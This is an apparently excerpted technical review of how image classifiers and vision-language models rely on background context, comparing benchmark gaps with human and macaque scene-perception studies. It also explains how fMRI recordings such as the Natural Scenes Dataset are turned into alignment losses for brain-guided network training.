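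Networks trained on ImageNet had gaps of 8 to 20 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these networks are more robust to the cues than CLIP. But the pictures were chosen based on CLIP's failures, so they can't fairly rank CLIP against other networks in general. *From What to How* (2025) used a different collection of misleading cues and found CLIP more robust to them than linear classifiers. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues has a similar selection problem because they drew its associations from GPT-4o's errors, although they then tested 15 models.

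*SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal's two groups as common and uncommon settings, but Wang and colleagues sorted them by CLIP's accuracy. Vultures in trees are in the hard group, where accuracy is lower, even though they are not a rare sight. The groups can also differ in more than the background, since flamingos photographed against the sky may be flying, while those photographed against water may be standing in it.

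In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much of the gap in error rates between easy and hard pictures the background explains. They masked parts of each picture to find which regions contributed most to CLIP's answer, and counted an error as background-driven if those regions lay mainly outside the animal. The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. By this count, background errors affect about 2.0% of easy pictures and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

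That estimate is probably too low. Suppose a bear's shape gives "polar bear" and "brown bear" almost equal scores. On snow, the background would lead the network to answer "polar bear". On grass, it might answer "brown bear" based on evidence from the bear itself. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, even though the lack of snow caused the error. So the critique shows that CounterAnimal's gap overstates reliance on backgrounds, but it is still unclear by how much.

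### How large are the gaps in recent models?

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, give the best-controlled recent figures for image classifiers. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted in objects from about 900 classes. They ranked each pasted object by how much its class differed from the erased object's class, so a bird might replace another bird or a television. Since every picture in this comparison is a composite, editing artefacts affect similar and dissimilar replacements alike.

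All 35 models lost accuracy as the object and its background became less alike. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and most dissimilar pairs, across convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP models. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, the particular object and background, and visible edges. The models were 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects with plain or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs, but that difference includes the effect of editing the images.

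Accuracy generally fell as the mismatch grew, but it rose on some backgrounds, mostly scenes with signs of people. The result also depends on how one measures the mismatch. Bersch and colleagues used distances derived from the weights of ten trained classifiers, and distances based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts produced different curves. A measure derived from classifiers might partly reflect which classes they already confuse, but the decline also appeared when the researchers took the distances from classifiers built on independently pretrained features.

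In one transformer, most of the extra errors at large distances came from pictures in which few patches, when examined individually, indicated the object. This suggests that an unfamiliar background can interfere with detecting the object as well as outweigh it in the final answer.

Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes into 20 settings each, such as beaches and living rooms. CLIP's accuracy on these images averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. The drop was very small for some classes and more than 50 points for others. But this test has no counterpart to mixed-same, and an editing model can change the object along with its setting. In ImageNet-9, editing sometimes reduced accuracy by more than the gap between match and mismatch sets, so the 23.8 points can't all be attributed to reliance on context.

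In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using photographs with and without a contextual cue. GPT-4 proposed things that often accompany each object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and an object detector found the photographs with the most and least evidence of each cue. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. In photographs that did not contain the object, the cue made false reports of it 26 times as frequent. This second test is useful because a model that answers "yes" to everything would have perfect accuracy on pictures that contain the object.

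Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the typical effect. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises an object in 80% of pictures whatever else is there. A researcher tests it with 20 irrelevant cues, using a separate set of 50 pictures with the cue and 50 without it each time. The largest of the 20 gaps would average about 15 percentage points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effects were real. They also warn against using the gaps to rank models.

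In the small test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5's F1 fell from 100 to about 61, and three other models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. With only 50 questions, a score near 60% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, but a drop of nearly 40 points is too large to be chance. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score, about 80. The objects present in the benchmark's pictures came from the smaller half by area, so object size may explain some of the errors there. One Llama model answered "no" to every question, so it was right whenever the object was absent and wrong whenever it was present.

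| Study | What it compares | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bersch and colleagues | Similar and dissimilar backgrounds, all pasted | 35 classifiers, including CLIP models | 9–19 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Original photographs and edited settings | One CLIP model | 23.8 points on average |
| Hosseini and colleagues | With and without the most harmful cue | GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 points |
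| Li and colleagues | Questions about expected and unexpected objects | Four vision-language models | 38–40 points of F1 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Losses of roughly 10 to 25 points are common, and the largest come from tests designed to find the most difficult cases. GPT-4.1's 24-point drop on computer-generated scenes, described earlier, is within this range. The newest large commercial model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025, so later models may do better.

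### A smaller gap can mean a worse network

Suppose a researcher tries two ways of reducing a network's reliance on context, with these invented results:

| Network | Match set | Mismatch set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Version A | 88% | 72.8% | 15.2 points |
| Version B | 80% | 64.8% | 15.2 points |

Both versions reduce the gap by 4.8 points, or 24%, so either could be reported as relying 24% less on context. Version A loses 2 points on the match set and gains 2.8 on the mismatch set, which might be a good tradeoff. Version B loses 10 points on the match set and 5.2 on the mismatch set, so its gap is smaller only because its match score fell further.

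Damage to a network can easily have this effect. If the original network ignored the picture in 24% of cases and guessed at random among four labels, its accuracy would be 0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 25% = 74.4% on the match set and 59.2% on the mismatch set. The gap would again be 15.2 points. Random guessing reduces the gap in proportion to how often the network guesses, so a network that only guesses has no gap.

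A model can have a smaller gap between the easy and hard groups and still be worse at recognising animals in unusual places. On CounterAnimal, LLaVA-1.5, an early vision-language model, scored 40% on the easy group and 30% on the hard group when choosing from 20 labels. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 85% and 70% when choosing from 1,000. The gap was 10 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 15 for the CLIP model.

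Showing that a remedy reduces reliance on context therefore requires measuring accuracy on both test sets before and after applying the remedy. The best evidence is higher accuracy on the mismatch set with little or no loss on the match set. This applies to any proposed remedy, including brain guidance, which Lin and colleagues tested on room pictures.

### Useful evidence, sample size and human scores

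Context can be useful evidence, so removing it can make a classifier less accurate. Xiao and colleagues estimated that their standard network needed the background to get about 35% of ordinary pictures right, while the background misled it on about 3%. A gap of zero between accuracy on the match and mismatch sets is therefore not always the right target. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by comparing networks with the optimal classifier, but this requires data whose statistics the researcher knows.

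Small test sets make gaps unreliable because the gap combines the sampling error of two accuracies. If the accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate sets of $n_1$ and $n_2$ pictures, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 100 pictures in each set and accuracies of 90% and 70%, the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 9 to 31 points. Detecting an improvement is harder because it requires comparing two uncertain gaps. If each network were tested on different pictures, each set would need about 1,000 pictures for the interval around the change from 20 to 15.2 points to just exclude zero. Testing both networks on the same pictures and comparing their answers one by one usually requires fewer.

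ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test pictures in each version, enough to measure a single accuracy gap between versions to within about 2 percentage points. That margin accounts only for the choice of test pictures. Retraining the same network from different random weights can also change its accuracy, so a convincing comparison needs several training runs.

Most of these studies also lack scores from people on the same pictures. Xiao and colleagues argue that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it how many points people would lose on mixed-rand. Li and colleagues checked 300 of their questions by hand and found errors in 2%, but that check measured the quality of the labels, not how well people would answer the questions. If people also lost 10 points on a mismatch set, a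 network's 15-point gap would seem much less peculiar to networks.

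## Do people and their brains depend on context too?

People also recognise objects less accurately in unlikely surroundings, at least when they see a picture only briefly. A network trained to resemble their brain activity might therefore learn some of the dependence on surroundings, such as grass or food, that the training is supposed to remove.

### Objects in the wrong place

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students line drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds each, too short a time to look at a second spot. Before each scene, the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". After it, a dot marked one position in the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been at that position. Students missed 24.9% of the objects that looked normal and 45.0% of those that broke a rule of ordinary scenes, for example by floating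 in the air or being far too large.

That 20-point difference overstates the effect of unlikely surroundings because it mixes several kinds of oddity. The researchers also calculated sensitivity (d′), which combines misses and false alarms and is zero for guessing. After they corrected for differences such as object size, sensitivity was 1.70 for normal objects and 1.42 for objects that were odd only because they were unlikely in that scene, such as a hydrant in a kitchen. For someone who favours neither answer, this is a drop from about 80% correct to 76%. Sensitivity was much lower for objects of the wrong size, at 0.61.

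Even the smaller drop may be partly due to guessing. A student who saw only a blur in a kitchen might say yes to "frying pan" and no to "fire hydrant". In *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) tried to remove this bias by naming the object after the scene instead of before it. Objects that suited their scene then had no advantage, and in one experiment people did better with the unsuitable ones.

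In Davenport and Potter's 2004 experiments, reprinted in Davenport's *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (2005), people had to come up with the names themselves. Twelve people saw 28 colour photographs for 80 milliseconds each and typed the name of the object in the foreground. The researchers had pasted each object into either its usual setting or another object's setting, so a sofa might appear in a living room or on an African plain. A second group of 12 named the settings, and a third group of 12 named objects and settings shown separately.

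| What people named | Shown alone | With its usual partner | With a swapped partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| Setting | 68% | 70% | 54% |

The match–mismatch gap for objects is 14 points, almost the same as the 14.3 points that Xiao and colleagues' network lost on random backgrounds. The tasks were too different for this to be more than a coincidence, since the network had no time limit and only nine possible answers.

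People's errors were less like the network's. For most objects, some background could make the network name the background's class, but people named the object that the scene suggested in only one of 168 trials with a swapped object. More often they left the answer blank or typed something vague. They knew that the object might not fit the scene, which probably discouraged them from guessing based on it. Still, the wrong scene seems mainly to have made the object harder to identify, and seldom to have led people to name the object they would expect there.

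Not all experiments find that a suitable scene helps. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people, who perceived objects less well when the objects suited their scene. One task was to spot a change and the other to discriminate between objects. The paper suggests this happens because the brain processes expected things less thoroughly. If so, people might need less detail to name a sofa in a living room, and also take in less detail about it.

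### A missing cue and a misleading one

Naming the setting is the closest parallel to recognising a kitchen by its layout, whether or not there is food in it. People correctly named 68% of the settings with no foreground object and 70% of those with the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy fell to 54% when the usual object was swapped for a misleading one.

A network that must recognise kitchens without food needs the first of these abilities. The experiment is only modest evidence that people have it, because the settings shown without a foreground object still contained other objects that provided contextual cues, such as a fireplace in the living room.

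Seeing one object can also help people recognise another. Davenport (2007) found that people reported two related objects more accurately than two unrelated ones, whether or not the objects suited the background. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper positions relative to each other.

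### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much context helps people recognize objects in everyday photographs. They marked an object, showed the photograph for 200 milliseconds and asked people to name the object in one word. When everything outside a tight box around the object was hidden, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied these scores by 4.7 and 1.1, to about 66% and 74%. Moderately blurring the surroundings made little difference, so a coarse impression of the scene could provide this help.

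The researchers' network, which processes the object and its surroundings in separate streams, gained by a factor of 2.5 on the smallest objects and 1.05 on the largest. The comparison with people is rough, because the network chose among 55 labels while people could type any word. People relied on context heavily when the object was hard to see and very little when it was clear, much as they should according to the calculation with food and room layout.

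Ordinary photographs seldom show objects out of context, so *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated household to vary gravity, relative size and the pairing of objects separately, across 36 kinds of object. People did better than existing computer vision models on the out-of-context images. A new model, built without brain recordings, explicitly combined information about the object and its context. It reached human-level performance and was more robust than the other models, which shows that a network can use context and still cope when context is misleading.

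### Macaques make similar errors

Some brain-guided training uses recordings from macaques, so how macaques use context matters too. *The Impact Of Scene Context On Visual Object Recognition*, a thesis from York University, reports that changing the context affects people and macaques in very similar ways. The experiments used 600 greyscale pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and chairs. In some pictures the background was blurred, scrambled or missing, and in others it came from the wrong kind of scene. Wrong backgrounds lowered accuracy by up to 13% in people and up to 10.4% in two macaques that had learned the objects from ordinary photographs.

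The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of two other macaques, which had never learned the task. These responses explained only part of the pattern that people and trained monkeys shared. The sample had only 122 reliable recordings, but extrapolating to larger samples still left some of the pattern unexplained. One possible reason is that the untrained animals had not learned which objects usually go together. A laboratory macaque has little chance to learn that food belongs in kitchens, so its recordings may reflect that association less than a person's would. They may also contain less information about what makes a room a kitchen.

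Artificial networks were least accurate on the same kinds of context change as people and monkeys, but so was a simple classifier that used only raw pixels. Across individual pictures, the networks explained at most 70% of the variation in accuracy that people and monkeys shared. So a network and a person can have similar match–mismatch gaps but fail on different pictures.

People and monkeys may make similar errors through different processes. Collet, Fize and VanRullen concluded in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* that the two species use different strategies to categorise objects in scenes.

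### What the scene-selective areas encode

The PPA, RSC and OPA respond more to places than to objects, but a place has both a layout and typical contents. *A Cortical Representation of the Local Visual Environment* (Epstein and Kanwisher, 1998) used fMRI to separate the two. The PPA responded almost as strongly to bare rooms as to furnished ones, and much less to the same furniture without the room. Its response also fell when the researchers broke up the pictures of rooms so that the walls and floor no longer formed a coherent space. These results suggest that the PPA encodes layout, which is the intended feature for "kitchen".

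Bar and Aminoff (2003) gave a different account in *Cortical Analysis of Visual Context*. They showed people single objects without any scene. Some objects, such as a roulette wheel, are strongly associated with one setting, while others could be almost anywhere. The objects associated with one setting produced stronger responses in parahippocampal cortex, which includes the PPA, and in retrosplenial cortex. They proposed that these regions store learned associations between things that occur together, and that places are one case among many.

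But a person who sees a roulette wheel may also picture a casino, and the PPA could be responding to the imagined room. Epstein and Ward (2010) tested this in *How Reliable Are Visual Context Effects in the Parahippocampal Place Area?* They found the extra response when they showed objects slowly, but did not find it reliably when they showed them too quickly for people to imagine much. This favours the layout explanation, although showing objects quickly could also interrupt people's recall of associations.

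Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object Representations in the Human Brain Reflect the Co-occurrence Statistics of Vision and Language*, provide more direct evidence for associations. They used a large collection of labelled scenes to describe each object by the things that usually appear with it. These descriptions partly predicted fMRI responses to the object on its own, most accurately in a region of parahippocampal cortex that overlaps the front of the PPA. Objects that share settings often have other things in common, such as size and use, so co-occurrence itself may not be the cause. Still, a network relies on the same kind of statistical link when it uses food to recognise a kitchen.

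The two accounts may both be right about the PPA. In *Deconstructing Visual Scenes in Cortex*, Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2013) varied the layout and furniture of simple rooms independently. PPA responses carried information about both, RSC responses only about the layout, and responses in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds strongly to objects, only about the furniture. The RSC result is hard to reconcile with Bar and Aminoff's results for retrosplenial cortex.

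The OPA seems to process mainly spatial information. In *Coding of Navigational Affordances in the Human Visual System*, Bonner and Epstein (2017) found that the OPA's responses reflected where a person could walk through a scene.

Brain areas that respond to objects can also help recognise places. MacEvoy and Epstein (2011), in *Constructing Scenes from Objects in Human Occipitotemporal Cortex*, found that the lateral occipital cortex's response to a kitchen resembled the average of its responses to a stove and a refrigerator, but found no such relationship in the PPA. A network trained to match the lateral occipital response could learn to recognise kitchens from their contents, a rule researchers want it to rely on less.

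### Backgrounds in the rest of the visual system

Brain areas outside scene-selective cortex also respond to the background. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while 62 people categorised objects. The same objects appeared with no background or with backgrounds of varying complexity. The signals began to differ between pictures with and without a background about 87 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and between object categories at about 110 milliseconds. The category difference was much weaker and so would take longer to stand out from noise, which makes the order less certain than the difference in strength.

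Loke and colleagues compared these EEG signals with four convolutional networks. Early layers separated pictures by background, and later layers increasingly separated them by category. The layers that separated backgrounds matched the EEG best. So a close match with brain activity doesn't show that a network identifies objects the way people do, because the match may come mostly from processing the background.

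The backgrounds in that study were phase-scrambled, so they kept a photograph's overall mix of coarse and fine detail but showed nothing recognisable, and could not evoke a link such as the one between cows and grass. The study measured something closer to the ability to separate an object from its background, which should help a network find a cow on any ground.

The brain may be able to keep information about context without letting it interfere with recognising the object. Lindsey and Issa analysed 12 datasets of monkey and human brain activity to see how visual areas encode an object's position and surroundings. According to the Issa Lab's *A picture is worth more than one word*, removing the separation between context, pose and identity made it harder to identify objects from activity in monkey cortex. A network that copied this separation could keep information about the beach without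 being misled by it when identifying the cow. But training a network to match only the overall size of the brain's responses would not necessarily reproduce the separation.

### What a network could take from the recordings

A voxel may respond to both a scene's layout and the objects associated with it. Suppose one voxel's response rises by 2 units for a kitchen layout and by 1 unit for food. It responds with 3 units to a kitchen with food, 2 to a kitchen without food, 1 to a bedroom with food and 0 to a bedroom without. A network with a feature that matched this voxel could classify all four scenes correctly by answering "kitchen" whenever the feature exceeds 1.5, although food would still affect its score. If food added 2 units and layout only 1, the same rule would mislabel the kitchen without food and the bedroom with food.

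These two voxels respond identically to pictures with the usual pairing, with 3 units for a kitchen with food and 0 for a bedroom without food. A network could reproduce those responses by detecting food alone. The Natural Scenes Dataset takes its photographs from COCO's everyday scenes, so most of its pictures probably keep such pairings. Training a network to predict even a voxel that responds only to layout might therefore teach it to detect food, unless the recordings include enough exceptions.

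Which brain area to use also depends on the label. Responses in the RSC or OPA may help a network recognise kitchens by their layout. For the cow on the beach, the same areas would mostly supply information about the beach, which is the misleading context.

The task people did during the recordings may also matter. When Davenport and Potter asked people to name both the object and the setting, average accuracy for settings fell from 62% to 46%, while accuracy for objects hardly changed. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, people judged whether they had seen each photograph before. Paying attention to anything memorable, including the food, helps with that task, and people don't need to decide what kind of room they are seeing.

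*Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) reviews evidence that brain signals carry information about an object's identity within 100 milliseconds. An object's typical position in the visual field affects the response at about 140 milliseconds, but a surrounding scene helps to classify a degraded object only after about 320 milliseconds. This later effect may depend on feedback from other brain areas. fMRI readings taken every 1.6 seconds combine these stages, so they may reflect both what people saw of the object and what they inferred from the scene. EEG and implanted electrodes can separate early responses from later ones. Using only the early responses might exclude some learned associations, but it could also exclude the later processing that helps people recognise an object in an unclear picture.

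## How is recorded brain activity turned into a training signal?

Brain-guided training adds a second term to the ordinary loss function:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{align}}$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The *alignment loss* $L_{\text{align}}$ measures how far the network's features are from the brain responses. The researcher chooses the weight $\alpha$, which sets how much label accuracy can be lost for a closer match. For example, a small change to the network that raises the task loss by 0.02 and lowers the alignment loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss only if $\alpha$ is above 0.2. Training is ordinary when $\alpha$ is zero, while a very large $\alpha$ would make the network match the recordings even where this made its labels worse.

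Researchers make most of the decisions before applying this formula, when they record the responses, separate them from noise, and choose which brain areas to compare with which layers.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Much of the work with human recordings uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022) describe in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. They screened 14 people in the scanner and invited the eight with the best data. They planned to show each person 10,000 photographs, three times each, over 40 sessions. Of these, 1,000 were the same for everyone and 9,000 were unique to each person. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap.

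Four people completed all 40 sessions, and the others completed 30 to 32. Each person saw between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs, and the dataset covers 70,566 in total. Allen and colleagues estimate that it is about 22 times as large as BOLD5000, the next largest dataset of its kind, counting both the number of viewings and the clarity of the signal. It is still much smaller than ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

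Lack of variety in the datasets is a bigger problem than their size. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined programs that reconstruct what a person saw from fMRI. Two recent methods worked well on the Natural Scenes Dataset but much worse on a dataset whose training and test images come from different categories. The researchers found that the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset form a limited number of clusters, and that the standard test photographs fall into the same clusters as the training ones. A model trained on such data can produce only blends of its training examples, a problem they call *output dimension collapse*. Adding clusters helped in their simulations. The programs they studied predict picture features from brain activity, but a model that predicts brain activity from picture features could have the same problem.

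Newer datasets may be more varied. Zerbe, Roth and colleagues presented one in May 2026, LAION-fMRI, which aims to cover natural images more broadly.

### From raw signal to reliable response

The change in blood oxygen after a photograph lasts much longer than four seconds, so the responses to successive photographs overlap. Allen and colleagues separated them by modelling each voxel's signal as a sum of curves, one for each viewing. The height of each curve is the estimated response to that viewing. They fitted the shape of the curve to each voxel, removed patterns of noise, and used ridge regression, which shrinks unstable estimates.

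The three viewings of each photograph make it possible to measure how reliable the estimates are. If a voxel responds to the picture, its three responses should be similar, and the differences between them indicate noise. The *noise ceiling* is the share of the variation in a voxel's responses that comes from the pictures:

$$\text{noise ceiling} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/m}$$

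Here $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the variance due to the pictures, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance between viewings of the same picture, and $m$ is the number of viewings in each average. In visual cortex, the noise ceiling averaged 36% for three viewings. The same formula gives about 16% for a single viewing. For a voxel with a 36% ceiling, even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only 0.60 with the recorded responses.

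The other 64% of the variation contains no information about the pictures. A flexible network could lower its alignment loss by memorising this noise for each training picture, so researchers try to remove as much of it as they can. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) took most of their data from the person with the highest noise ceiling. They averaged responses across repeated viewings, which left 9,841 photographs, and set aside 982 for testing. They then used principal component analysis to replace the voxels with a smaller set of combined measurements that kept at least 95% of the variance.

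Repeated responses to the same photograph differ by more than noise, which makes averaging them less effective. The task was to recognise repeated photographs, and Allen and colleagues found that in several participants, activity in nearly the whole cortex differed between photographs the participant recognised and those the participant correctly called new. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* also reports a gradual change in V1 in the same dataset. An average over viewings months apart therefore mixes somewhat different responses.

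### Choosing brain areas and network layers

Shao and colleagues used an anatomical atlas to define seven areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), and trained a separate network toward each. One of the seven, in the posterior parahippocampal cortex, overlaps the PPA. Lin and colleagues chose voxel patterns that were less sensitive to the shortcut cues. Researchers can only tell that a voxel is insensitive to food by comparing its responses to rooms with and without food, so this kind of selection requires them to suspect a particular cue before training starts.

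Differences in data quality also make it hard to compare brain areas. TO had a higher noise ceiling than the other areas, and Shao and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network guided by TO did best because of what TO encodes or because its recordings were clearer.

Researchers must also choose which network layers to match to each brain area. They often match early areas to early layers and later areas to later ones. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) instead uses layer-selectors, which learn the best-matching layers for each part of the brain from the recordings. Shao and colleagues matched all seven areas to the same point in the network, just after the last convolutional block. An alignment loss there also changes the earlier layers, because its gradient passes back through them.

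At this attachment point, the network has already averaged each feature over the whole picture, so the part that predicts brain responses has no direct record of where a feature occurred. It can use the arrangement of a room only if earlier layers have encoded that arrangement as a feature.

### Predicting voxels from features

Suppose the chosen layer gives a list of features $f_i$ for picture $i$, and the chosen brain area gives a list of responses $r_i$. The two lists usually differ in length, and no feature corresponds to any particular voxel. The commonest solution is a linear map, a table of weights $W$ that predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of features. The alignment loss is then the mean squared error over $n$ pictures and $v$ voxels:

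$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{nv}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W f_i + b - r_i\rVert^2$$

Here $b$ is a constant for each voxel. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ together with the network. Lin and colleagues used a mean squared error of this general kind. Shao and colleagues used a similar loss but summed the errors across measurements instead of averaging them. With a sum, an area with more measurements has a larger loss, so the same $\alpha$ can push the network more strongly toward one area than toward another.

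The alignment loss can be zero even when the linear map ignores some of a layer's features. Suppose a layer has 512 features, of which 500 predict the voxels perfectly and 12 detect food. If $W$ gives those 12 features a weight of zero, the alignment loss is zero, but the final layer can still use them to predict "kitchen". York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in existing networks, some of which researchers had considered brain-like even though they rely on internal components that the brain does not appear to use. A map in the opposite direction, from voxels to features, could help reveal these components, since the voxels would predict them poorly.

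A stricter map would pair each feature with one brain measurement, but this can penalise harmless differences. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) analyse this problem in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If each unit in one system encodes a single property and each unit in the other mixes three unrelated properties equally, the correlation between the best-matching units is only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even though both systems contain the same information. Voxels almost certainly mix properties too, so one-to-one pairing would be a poor choice for fMRI.

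### Matching dissimilarities between pictures

Another approach avoids the map by comparing pictures with each other. For each pair of pictures, the researcher measures how different the brain's two responses are, for example as one minus their correlation. The same calculation on the network's features gives a second set of dissimilarities. If $D_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between pictures $i$ and $j$, the loss is

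$$L_{\text{dis}} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(D^{\text{net}}_{ij} - D^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\right)^2$$

An invented example uses three pictures: a kitchen with food, a kitchen without food and a bathroom with food.

| Pair | Brain | Network | Network minus brain | Effect of lowering the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two kitchens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | pulls them together |
| Kitchen with food and bathroom | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | pushes them apart |
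| Kitchen without food and bathroom | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | pulls them slightly together |

The two kitchens are the most similar pair in the brain data, but the network represents the two pictures with food as most similar. The loss is $(0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.24$. Its gradient for each pair is proportional to the difference between the brain and network similarities, so it is six times as large for the first two pairs as for the third.

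We can estimate the contributions of room and food by treating each dissimilarity as the sum of one amount if the rooms differ and another if only one picture has food. The best-fitting amounts for the brain are 0.8 for the room and 0.1 for the food. For the network, they are about 0.23 and 0.73. Lowering the loss therefore makes the network's dissimilarities depend mainly on the room instead of the food.

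The picture of a bathroom with food is essential because, as with single voxels, a network could match the brain data by detecting food alone if every picture kept the usual pairing of room and food. A random batch of training pictures may contain few exceptions to that pairing.

The loss also doesn't specify which features should make the two kitchens similar. A network could match all three brain values by detecting the cooker in both kitchens, which would replace one contextual cue with another. Any unit can encode any property, as long as the resulting dissimilarities match the brain values. If the researcher measures dissimilarity by correlation, the loss doesn't constrain the overall strength of the features either.

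### Three other alignment losses

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses similarities instead of dissimilarities. The researcher first subtracts the average feature list from each picture's features, then multiplies the lists for each pair of pictures element by element and adds up the products. This gives a table of similarities $K$ for the network, and the same steps give a table $B$ for the brain. The loss is

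$$L_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}}$$

The fraction is 1 when the two tables are the same up to an overall scale. Multiplying all the features by the same number, or rotating them among the units, doesn't change it. The features that vary most between pictures dominate the result. A food feature that varies little between pictures would therefore have little effect on the loss, though the final layer could still give it a large weight.

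Different measures can give conflicting results for the same network. In the three-picture example, the correlation between the brain's dissimilarities and the network's is about −0.48, which suggests that the network organises the pictures quite differently from the brain. If the dissimilarities are squared distances, the CKA fraction is about 0.59, which looks like a moderate match. The results differ partly because CKA includes each picture's similarity with itself, which has a large effect when there are only three pictures.

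*Deep canonical correlation* searches for whatever the two lists have in common. Two small networks, $g$ and $h$, first transform the features and the brain responses. The method then finds weighted sums of their outputs that correlate as strongly as possible across pictures:

$$L_{\text{DCC}} = -\sum_{k}\text{corr}\left(a_k^{\top}g(f),\; b_k^{\top}h(r)\right)$$

The weights $a_k$ and $b_k$ define the $k$th pair of sums, and each new pair must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This loss constrains the network even less than CKA does, because it ignores how strong a feature is. A weak signal for room layout could produce a high correlation even if food still dominated the layer. With few pictures and many measurements, the method can also find high correlations by chance, so it needs a limit on the number or size of the weights.

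A *contrastive loss* turns alignment into a matching task. For each picture in a batch, the network's features should be more similar to the brain's response to that picture than to its responses to the others:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features for picture $i$, passed through a trained map, and the brain's response to picture $j$. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the wrong responses that are most similar to the features. The features only need to pick out the right response from the batch. If only one picture in the batch shows food and the brain area responds to food, detecting food is enough to match that picture. A batch of similar kitchens would require finer distinctions, but these could still be based on objects rather than layout.

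All these losses act on the layer where the researcher applies them. The task loss still sets the final layer's weights, so that layer can use any feature that helps predict the labels.

### Neural predictors

The eight participants saw about 70,000 photographs, none of which came from ImageNet. To train a network on ImageNet toward brain activity, researchers therefore need a *neural predictor*, a model that takes a picture and estimates how a brain area would respond to it.

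Shao and colleagues built a predictor for each brain area from ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. They replaced its final layer with one output for each combined measurement (1,084 for V1), trained it on 8,859 photographs and the recorded responses, and then fixed its weights. During guided training, the predictor and the new network received the same ImageNet picture, and the alignment loss compared the new network's estimate with the predictor's.

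To keep the new pictures similar to the old ones, the researchers ran a standard classifier on the photographs from the brain study and used only the 50 ImageNet categories it returned most often. This makes the predictors' estimates more trustworthy, but it also means the new pictures probably share many of the old pairings between objects and settings.

A predictor can instead learn all its features from brain data. Allen and colleagues trained such a network, GNet, to predict responses in V1 to V4. It did poorly with a few thousand viewings. With far more data, it roughly equalled a model built on AlexNet, an older network trained on labelled pictures. With data from several people, it did slightly better. Avoiding features from a classifier therefore takes a lot of recordings. Learning features this way also doesn't remove the pairings in the photographs.

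### How a predictor can pass on a shortcut

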